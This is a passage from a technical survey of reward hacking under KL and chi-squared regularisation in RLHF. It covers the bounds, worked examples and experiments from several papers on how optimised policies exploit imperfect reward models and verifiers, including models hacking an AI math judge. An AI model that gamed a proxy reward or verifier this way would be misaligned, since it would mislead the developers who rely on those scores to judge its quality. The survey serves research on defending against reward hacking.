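| 0.001 | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10 | 76% | no limit |

Pinsker's inequality holds for any base probability but is loose when that probability is close to zero, so the exact calculation is much more reassuring for rare behaviours. But even a divergence of 0.01 nats allows the behaviour to become about 1,600 times more common.

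Making the behaviour rarer in the base model helps little. When q is tiny, p is roughly the radius divided by ln(1/q), which grows slowly as q shrinks. If the base probability were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the behaviour's probability could still reach 5.9% within a ball of radius 1 nat.

Whether 0.16% is acceptable depends on how harmful the response is. The bounds on expected return are fractions of the full range of rewards, which includes the reward for the worst response. Suppose ordinary responses have true rewards between 0 and 1 and the harmful one has −999. Producing it 0.16% of the time then lowers the expected return by about 1.6, which is more than the difference between the best and worst ordinary responses. An ε that is a small fraction of the range may therefore still be far too large.

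If the KL limit applies only to the average over 1,000 equally common prompts, a limit of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on one of them, where the behaviour could become 76% likely. The probability of the behaviour over all prompts would still be below 0.1%.

### A limit on distance but not on direction

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply this kind of bound to training in which an automated verifier accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The proxy return is the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and the true return is the probability that the response is correct.

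If training is exact gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective, starting at the reference policy, the earlier limit on the optimum's divergence holds throughout training. The divergence can never exceed (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance probability. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is K, the probability of a hack is within √(K/2) of its initial value.

With typical coefficients, this guarantees very little. If the verifier initially accepts 40% of responses and β is 0.1, the divergence could be as high as 6 nats, which is too large for the bound to limit the probability of a hack. To guarantee that this probability changes by no more than 10 percentage points, the divergence must be at most 0.02 nats, which requires a β of 30. With that β, the optimal policy raises the acceptance rate only from 40% to about 41%.

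Moya and colleagues point out that the KL penalty limits how much the policy changes, not the direction of the change. It does not guarantee that hacks become rarer or prevent correct responses from becoming rarer. A small change also does not guarantee a low rate of hacking. If the reference policy produces hacks 30% of the time, a guarantee that this rate changes by at most 10 percentage points still allows 40%.

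Pulling a policy back towards its reference can even make it worse. In the paper's example for a related penalty, a prompt has one correct and one incorrect response, and the verifier accepts both. If the current policy favours the correct response more strongly than the reference does, restoring the reference proportions makes errors more common. A KL penalty would have the same effect here, because the verifier rewards both responses equally and so only the penalty changes the policy.

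### A weak proxy can still be useful

A hackable proxy may still improve on the base policy if training optimises it gently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. Most of the paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by fully optimising almost any fixed reward for outcomes, unless designers put an impractical amount of information into it. Goldilocks' Law concerns an agent under tighter limits.

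The baseline is the best average true return that a policy can achieve if someone chooses it without information about the actual environment or the designer's actual preferences. Several policies may tie for this position, and the agent starts from an equal mixture of them. It then picks the distribution over policies that maximises

λ × proxy return − KL divergence from the starting mixture.

The factor λ measures optimisation pressure and corresponds to 1/β in the earlier notation. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits of information about the true reward the proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline at some positive λ.

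Their proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small positive number η and adding independent random noise to each outcome's score. As λ rises from zero, the average true return initially changes at a rate of η times the average variance of true return among the starting policies. The theorem assumes that those policies sometimes differ in true return, so this rate is positive, and a small enough amount of pressure increases true return on average.

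The theorem establishes a gain only on average, so it does not protect a developer whose particular proxy happens to be bad. Suppose two starting policies lead to outcomes with true rewards of 0 and 1, η is 0.1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy ranks the better policy higher only about 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. The expected gain comes from the small excess of good cases over bad ones.

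The noise must also be independent of the true reward. A reward model with a consistent preference for long or flattering answers may not meet this condition. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and it proves that a suitable λ exists without giving its value. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce. Still, their result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a proxy must be unhackable to be worth optimising.

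### Choosing the radius without seeing the true reward

Defenders of the strict standard can reply that applying it requires no knowledge of the optimiser. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In another case, better optimisation led a simulated running robot to learn a cartwheeling movement so effective that it broke the simulator. An estimate of which policies training is likely to find may therefore fail when someone improves the training method.

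This is a strong objection to probabilistic unhackability. It is weaker against the bounds for a KL ball, which hold for any optimiser that keeps the policy inside the ball. The harder problem for those bounds is choosing the radius. Without information about the proxy's errors, a developer can rely only on the general Pinsker bound, which is informative at radii that leave the policy little room to improve. A larger radius might be safe if the proxy is accurate or if harmful behaviour is rare in the base model, but showing either requires evidence about the true reward.

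Such evidence is hard to get for rare failures. If reviewers examine 10,000 responses from the base model and find no harmful ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harmful rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A policy within a KL limit of 1 nat could raise a rate of 3 in 10,000 to 18%. The reviewers must also be able to recognise every harmful response, which amounts to knowing the true reward for the cases that matter most.

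Watching the proxy during training doesn't solve the problem either. Wahi notes that true performance may start to decline before the proxy stops improving, so deciding when to stop requires separate evidence of quality. Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result for verifiers. They imagine two worlds with the same verifier, where the correct responses in one are the hacks in the other. The training records and KL measurements are identical in both, so a method that uses only those records must update the model in the same way. If the update makes hacks rarer in one world, it makes correct responses rarer in the other, so no such method can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses.

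But a developer would need this information under the strict standard too. To confirm that a proxy is unhackable on a KL ball, a developer would have to know the true reward up to scale and offset, and could then optimise it directly. The approximate standard requires only a known limit on the proxy's errors or on how often the base model misbehaves. Independent checks can supply part of that information. In the verifier setting, each accepted response that a human labels as correct or incorrect rules out every possible world in which the label would be different.

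## The dispute over whether KL is the right measure of closeness

A KL ball large enough for useful improvement can also let rare behaviours become common, so some researchers still keep the trained model close to a base model but measure closeness differently. They usually use the chi-squared divergence (χ²) from the proof about KL balls, which sums each response's squared change in probability divided by its base probability.

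### The cost of making rare responses common

Raising a behaviour's probability from q to p requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, a limit on KL divergence allows a much larger increase than the same limit on chi-squared divergence.

| Radius | Highest probability in a KL ball | Highest probability in a chi-squared ball |
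| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.32% |

The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because a KL ball allows more change than a chi-squared ball of the same radius. KL is never more than ln(1 + χ²), so the chi-squared ball of radius 1 lies inside a KL ball of radius 0.69 nats. That KL ball still lets the behaviour reach about 6.8%.

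The same difference appears when developers use a penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a penalty of β times the sum of KL and half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards run from 0 to R, training with a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β.

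Suppose one prompt has two equally likely responses, and the proxy correctly gives 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. On a second prompt, the proxy wrongly gives 1 to a response with a one-in-a-million probability and 0 to everything else.

| Penalty | Probability of the better common response | Probability of the overrated rare response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL, β = 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 2.2% |
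| KL, β = 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.0009% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0009% |

A stronger KL penalty suppresses the rare response just as well, but it also holds back the useful change on the first prompt.

Chi-squared divergence also has a drawback, because limiting it restricts useful rare responses as tightly as harmful ones. Making a response with base probability 1% certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 99. The gap is larger for long responses. Suppose tuning changes the distribution of each of 1,000 independent tokens by a chi-squared divergence of 0.02, or a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The KL divergences add up to about 10 nats, but the chi-squared divergences compound to about 400 million. A chi-squared limit near 1 on complete responses would therefore allow very little change in long answers.

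### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more general reason to prefer chi-squared. They start from how people choose proxies. A designer of traffic controls might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When they trained simulated autonomous cars on this proxy, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but left everyone on the ramps waiting. The proxy failed because the cars behaved in a way that ordinary drivers almost never do.

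They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is a much weaker standard than unhackability, since it only compares policies with the base policy.

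Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives a lower bound on how much a policy π improves on the base policy:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The true gain is the true return of π minus that of the base policy, and the proxy gain is the same difference in proxy return. Each gain is divided by σ, the standard deviation of its reward under the base policy, to remove the reward's arbitrary scale. The square root term, subtracted to allow for possible error, grows as π moves away from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. The theorem requires the base policy to have some chance of doing anything π does.

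The proof starts by shifting and scaling both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The scaled proxy minus r times the scaled true reward then has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from the base policy to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of this difference can therefore rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

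In the earlier three-response example, where the proxy's only error is to overrate response B, the correlation under the base policy is 0.967. For the policy (0.48, 0.35, 0.17), which forms an inversion with the base, the theorem limits the loss of true return to 0.0101, and the actual loss is 0.0100. For the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.20.

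A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee, although the factor 1/r seems to suggest the opposite. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of true reward, is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, that limit is 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

Switching from KL to chi-squared divergence does not make strict unhackability possible. A chi-squared ball also contains an open subset, so Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues still applies. The deduction in the new bound disappears only when r is 1. With full support, the proxy must then be a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, which Theorem 1 already allowed.

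### Measuring the correlation

The bound can be far too pessimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the true and proxy returns, but the bound never rises above zero. In one case, two thirds of prompts have two possible responses, which the base policy chooses with equal probability. The good response has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, and the bad one has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The remaining prompts have one response, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy is 0.5. Always giving the good response raises the true return by 0.67, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.49.

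The correlation is low here because the two rewards rank prompts differently, and no policy can change the prompts. If we subtract each prompt's average under the base policy from both rewards, the correlation becomes 1 and the bound gives the exact gain of 0.67. This difference in ranking comes from the harmless prompt offset in the earlier theorem, so a developer would do better to measure correlation within prompts.

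Estimating the correlation r requires some true labels, but only for responses that the base policy produces. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error on those responses is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 0.9. This average error is easier to check than the proxy's worst error, which Wahi's bound needs.

Rare disasters remain a problem. A response with a true reward of −1,000 that occurs once in a million adds about 1 to the variance of the true reward. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is more than all other responses contribute together. Reviewers who read 10,000 responses have only about a 1% chance of seeing it, so they would usually overestimate the correlation and underestimate the possible loss. A chi-squared limit still limits the loss better than KL does. At a radius of 1, this response could lower the expected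 return by about 1, compared with about 95 under a KL limit of 1 nat.

### Why small changes in each action can add up

The chi-squared divergence in Theorem 5.1 compares two policies' occupancy measures, which give the share of discounted time each policy spends on each state-action pair. Penalties on action distributions instead compare the policies' action probabilities in each state and average the result over the states visited.

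Theorem A.5 of *Correlated Proxies* shows that an averaged penalty on action distributions does not guarantee that the true reward improves over many steps. For any correlation between 0 and 1, any measure in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward.

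In the construction, an agent in a good state has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad one. The proxy swaps the values of these two states but is right about two others, which keeps the overall correlation positive. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9999, the base policy moves to the bad state with probability 0.01% per step, and another policy does so with probability 0.02%. In the good state, their action distributions are only 0.00004 nats apart. But for runs that start there, the share of discounted time spent in the bad state rises from a half to two thirds. If the discount factor moves closer to 1 and the transition probabilities shrink in proportion to the remaining gap, the divergence per step gets smaller while these shares barely change.

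If we add up the discounted KL over the run instead of averaging it, the total is about 0.13 nats however close the discount factor is to 1. A summed KL penalty therefore does register the change, though it still has KL's weakness with rare events.

This problem doesn't arise in single-turn chat. If the model's only action is to choose a complete response, its choice doesn't affect which prompts it sees, so comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy measures. If each token is treated as a separate action, each piece of text can be reached by only one sequence of actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the token-level divergences. They expect the two approaches to differ once developers train agents on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

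### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, a chatbot, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. They trained each combination with five random seeds. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty coefficient, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
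| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The experiments support the switch to occupancy measures more strongly than the switch to chi-squared. In the glucose task, both action penalties did slightly worse than the base policy and both occupancy penalties did much better, with little difference between KL and chi-squared. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task. For the chatbot, its advantage over KL was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy.

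The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack that model too. They also used the true reward to choose the best coefficient for each method, which a developer could not do in practice.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail more drastically. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has a proxy return above the target. If utility is light-tailed, such a policy can have almost no more utility than the base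 policy.

The proof raises the total probability of rewards above a very high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over those rewards' original total probability. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, if the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, the average error is 1.5. A policy that produces errors above a million in 0.01% of its responses raises the average error to more than 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. The quality of the other 99.99% of responses doesn't change.

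Strictly, this requires unbounded rewards. A language model with a limit on response length has a maximum proxy reward, so the earlier bound based on the range of the errors applies. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a reward is heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it can take very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The range of the errors is then too large for the earlier bound to be useful. A developer can avoid the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can create new errors. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would get the same reward for any loss beyond the cap.

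Two inequalities in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) show why chi-squared works better for heavy-tailed errors. The KL inequality uses the base policy's average of e raised to the power of the error, which is infinite for heavy-tailed errors like the one in the example. The chi-squared inequality uses only the average squared error. It says the average error under a new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root mean squared error under the base policy. At a chi-squared divergence of 3, a reward model with a root mean squared error of 0.1 under the base policy can therefore be off by at most 0.2 on average.

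In the example where the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, the variance is finite, and a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the average error to rise by at most 0.87. The policy with errors above a million has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion. But if the probability is 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same construction can make the average error arbitrarily large despite a chi-squared limit.

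Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

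Light tails help only if the errors are also independent of true utility. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β raises average utility by the variance of utility divided by β, however large the errors are. But Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose errors average zero at every level of utility but vary only among middling responses. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting for higher scores stops improving utility. They suspect that such dependence explains why overoptimisation occurs even though reward models appear light-tailed.

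### Rewards learned from too few comparisons

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trace some reward errors to gaps in the training data. In their example, the base policy gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The safe response is worth 0.5, and the rare ones are worth 1 and 0. Often the data contain neither rare response, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong order.

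With n = 10,000 and a β of 0.054, the KL-optimal policy for the mistaken reward gives the worthless response about half the time, and more often if β is smaller. The combined penalty with the same β lowers that to about 0.05%. A larger β protects the KL policy in this example, but no β does in a more elaborate example from the paper.

The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its base probability, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. With enough data, the policy trained with χPO does nearly as well as any comparison policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base is small. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the least well-covered policy the model can express. The χPO theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal solution, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't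 know.

### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with correlation r. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the lowest possible true gain of a policy with proxy gain g is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

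Laidlaw and colleagues deduct for the policy's whole distance from the base, while the deduction here covers only the part of the movement that doesn't contribute to the proxy gain. This raises the guaranteed gain for the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in the three-response example from 0.13 to 0.15. If a policy changes each response's probability by a fixed multiple of the response's base probability times its scaled proxy score, χ² equals g² and the deduction is zero.

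Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw and colleagues had given too few updates to the network they used to estimate the divergence. Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the original method trains this network to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and estimates the divergence from its output. Some trained policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never does. Training the network for longer reduced this and improved worst-case returns. The robust objective improved them further while remaining competitive on true reward.

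The guarantee holds only if the assumed correlation, r, is right. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They say no principled method for choosing r exists. A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but its performance declined when the true reward included features missing from training.

### When no penalty weight works

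A penalty can prevent harm without producing the desired behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four gridworlds. They compared a safe pretrained policy, one trained on the true reward and one trained on the flawed proxy. For each of ten seeds, they calculated whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest.

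Across the four environments and two ways of turning the learned values into policies, a workable weight existed in only 29% of cases for the square root of chi-squared and 24% for KL. In one environment, Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked for either measure.

Suppose, for example, that the safe policy has a proxy return of 10, the desired policy has 14 at a distance of 4, and the hacking policy has 30 at a distance of 6. The weight must be below 1 for the desired policy to beat the safe one, but above 8 for it to beat the hacking one.

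The test ranked only three given policies, so penalised training might still have found another that improved on the safe one. It also doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, which guarantees protection from loss but doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. How well a penalty of this kind works depends heavily on the base policy, and it works best when good behaviour is already close to that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found a useful penalty in their version of the tomato task, whereas Opryshko and colleagues found one in at most 30% of seeds in theirs.

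*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes steering training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the reward, because its theory links flatness to the accuracy of the reward model. In its language-model experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty and stopped models from hacking an AI judge of mathematical answers. Periodically resetting the reference policy also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards.

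## Whether training moves towards the inversions

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues concerns every pair of policies in a KL ball, but a training run visits only a few of those policies. A developer who relies on a KL penalty despite the theorem is in effect assuming that the inversions lie off the path that training follows. For the exact optimum of the penalised objective, both that path and the rate at which true reward changes along it have simple formulas.

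### The path that a KL penalty traces

For one prompt with base probabilities b(y), the exponential tilt is

π_β(y) = b(y) × exp(proxy(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives proxy(y) = β ln(π_β(y) / b(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the penalised objective, we get, for any policy π,

J_proxy(π) − β × KL(π ‖ b) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π is the tilt and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only optimum.

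Relaxing the penalty means lowering β, or raising λ = 1/β. As λ rises, the probability of each response changes at the rate π(y) × (proxy(y) − J_proxy(π)), so responses with above-average proxy scores gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by the true reward and summing gives the rate at which the true return changes:

Σ π(y) × true(y) × (proxy(y) − J_proxy(π)).

The rate at which true return changes as the penalty weakens is the covariance of the true reward and the proxy under the current policy. True return rises while the covariance is positive and falls when it turns negative. With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

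In the earlier three-response example, the base policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the true rewards are (0, 1, 2) and the proxy rewards are (0, 1.5, 2). The average product of the two rewards is 1.25 and the product of their averages is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, so their covariance under the base policy is 0.655.

| Coefficient β | Tilted policy (A, B, C) | True return | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
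| no optimisation | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.38, 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.40, 0.44 | 1.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.03, 0.35, 0.63 | 1.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001, 0.11, 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.05 |

The pair is hackable, but true return rises throughout the tilt. The inversion with the base policy takes probability away from C, but the tilt never does, because C has the highest proxy score. The tilt begins by moving probability away from A, with 46% of it going to B and 54% to C.

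### Proxies that rank the responses correctly

The same holds for every proxy that never reverses the true ranking of two responses to the same prompt. The covariance can be written as a sum over pairs of responses,

½ Σ π(y) × π(y′) × (true(y) − true(y′)) × (proxy(y) − proxy(y′)).

If the two rewards rank y and y′ the same way, the last two factors have the same sign, so their product is positive. If either reward ties them, the product is zero. The covariance is therefore never negative under any policy, so lowering β never lowers true return on any prompt.

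The policy with the highest proxy return in a KL ball is always a tilt, so this result implies that, for a proxy of this kind, that policy is at least as good as the base policy whatever the ball's radius. Theorem 1 also requires the right gaps between scores, which is why the earlier example with two prompts is hackable. Even there, the tilt at β = 1 raises the probabilities of the two good responses from 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.95.

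### Where gradient training departs from the tilt

A trained network only approximates the tilt. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that drawing even one token from the exact tilt would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Training instead takes gradient steps, which can lower true return even when the proxy ranks every response correctly.

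Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse gradient training without a KL penalty. In the simplest case they consider, the model has a separate parameter for each response, and a step changes that parameter in proportion to

π(y) × (proxy(y) − J_proxy(π)).

The tilt changes it in proportion to the proxy score alone. The extra factor π(y) means that common responses move first.

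Suppose the base policy gives outputs A, B and C probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), with true rewards (0, 0.1, 2) and proxy rewards (0, 1.9, 2). The covariance at the base is 0.027, so the tilt immediately raises true return. A gradient step from the base lowers it, however. B's proxy reward is only 0.09 above average, while C's is 0.19 above, but B is 18 times as common, so the step strengthens B far more and C's probability falls. With a KL penalty and enough steps, the model should end at the tilt, but a run that stops early may leave true return below its starting value.

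A network that can change in only a few directions may never reach the tilt. Suppose the network in the three-response example can only shift probability from A and C to B, in the same proportions as in the earlier inversion. Training on the proxy could then take the model to (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), which raises the proxy return from 0.85 to 0.925 and lowers the true return from 0.70 to 0.65.

### When the covariance turns negative

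If the proxy reverses some rankings, true return can fall even along the exact tilt. Wahi's illustration with five outputs has two such proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

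Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs and overrates the two rare ones. Its covariance with the true reward at the base is 0.103. As the penalty weakens, true return rises from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at β = 0.05, the weakest penalty in the illustration. According to the formula, true return peaks at a β of about one sixth, where the policy is 1.15 nats from the base. At that point a and b together have only 14% of the probability, and most further gains in proxy return come from moving probability from c, the best output, to d and e. Once β drops below about 0.04, the tilted policy has a lower true return than the base policy.

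Proxy B overrates an output that the base policy already produces half the time. The covariance at the base is −0.028, so true return falls from the start, and by β = 0.05 true return is about 0.095. A smaller KL ball would limit this loss, but true return would not improve at any radius above zero.

Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly. Under proxy A, its true return peaks at about 0.680 when n = 8, then approaches 0.1 as n grows and it selects output e almost every time. Under proxy B, its true return also declines from the base model's value.

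Khalaf and colleagues list four shapes that such a curve can take: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their Theorem 1 says that for best-of-n, exponential tilts and some related methods, true return has at most one turning point. The theorem is too broad as stated, because true return can turn twice under an exponential tilt. Suppose four responses have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12, 0.0003 and 0.00000001. True return rises from 0.12 at the base to 0.79 at β = 1/4, falls to 0.19 at β = 1/8, then climbs towards 1 as β shrinks further. A developer who sees true reward start to fall therefore can't be sure that it will keep falling, or that a later recovery will last.

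### Overoptimisation curves

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, used its preferences to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in true reward closely followed

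d × (u − v × d) for best-of-n, and d × (u − v × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants u and v depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = u/(2v), and larger proxies gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

True return can fall only if the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the response, as they do in Wahi's example. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the tilt keeps them independent, so the covariance is the variance of the true reward, which is never negative. This extends the result of Kwa and colleagues for normally distributed errors to any error whose tail is light enough for the tilt to exist.

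Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At any given divergence from the initial model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same curve of true reward against divergence, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent reasoning models are trained without the penalty.

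Later work extended the curves to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. Where a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best to leave the base model unchanged. In a separate test, they made the proxy wrong only about the responses it ranked in the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, choosing the strength of selection well gave 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response, but choosing that strength requires a sample of true rewards.

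The most recent update, from September 2026, concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base, chosen using M comparisons, can gain at most

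σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of M, and doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward rose almost linearly with √(ln M), both for best-of-n and for an exponential tilt over 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. With noisy labels, a straight line in ln M fitted about as well. These experiments select or reweight samples and do not train a policy.

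Their theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they reverse. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. On average, any policy's true return then equals its proxy return, so optimising harder can increase divergence without raising true return, but does not lower it. The falls in measured curves therefore depend on proxies that use their data less well. These falls can be severe in actual training. In the loophole experiment by Deng and colleagues, true reward fell to zero despite a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a similar collapse in a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on mathematics with a larger model as judge, even though the judge could see the correct answers.

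### Geometry and early stopping

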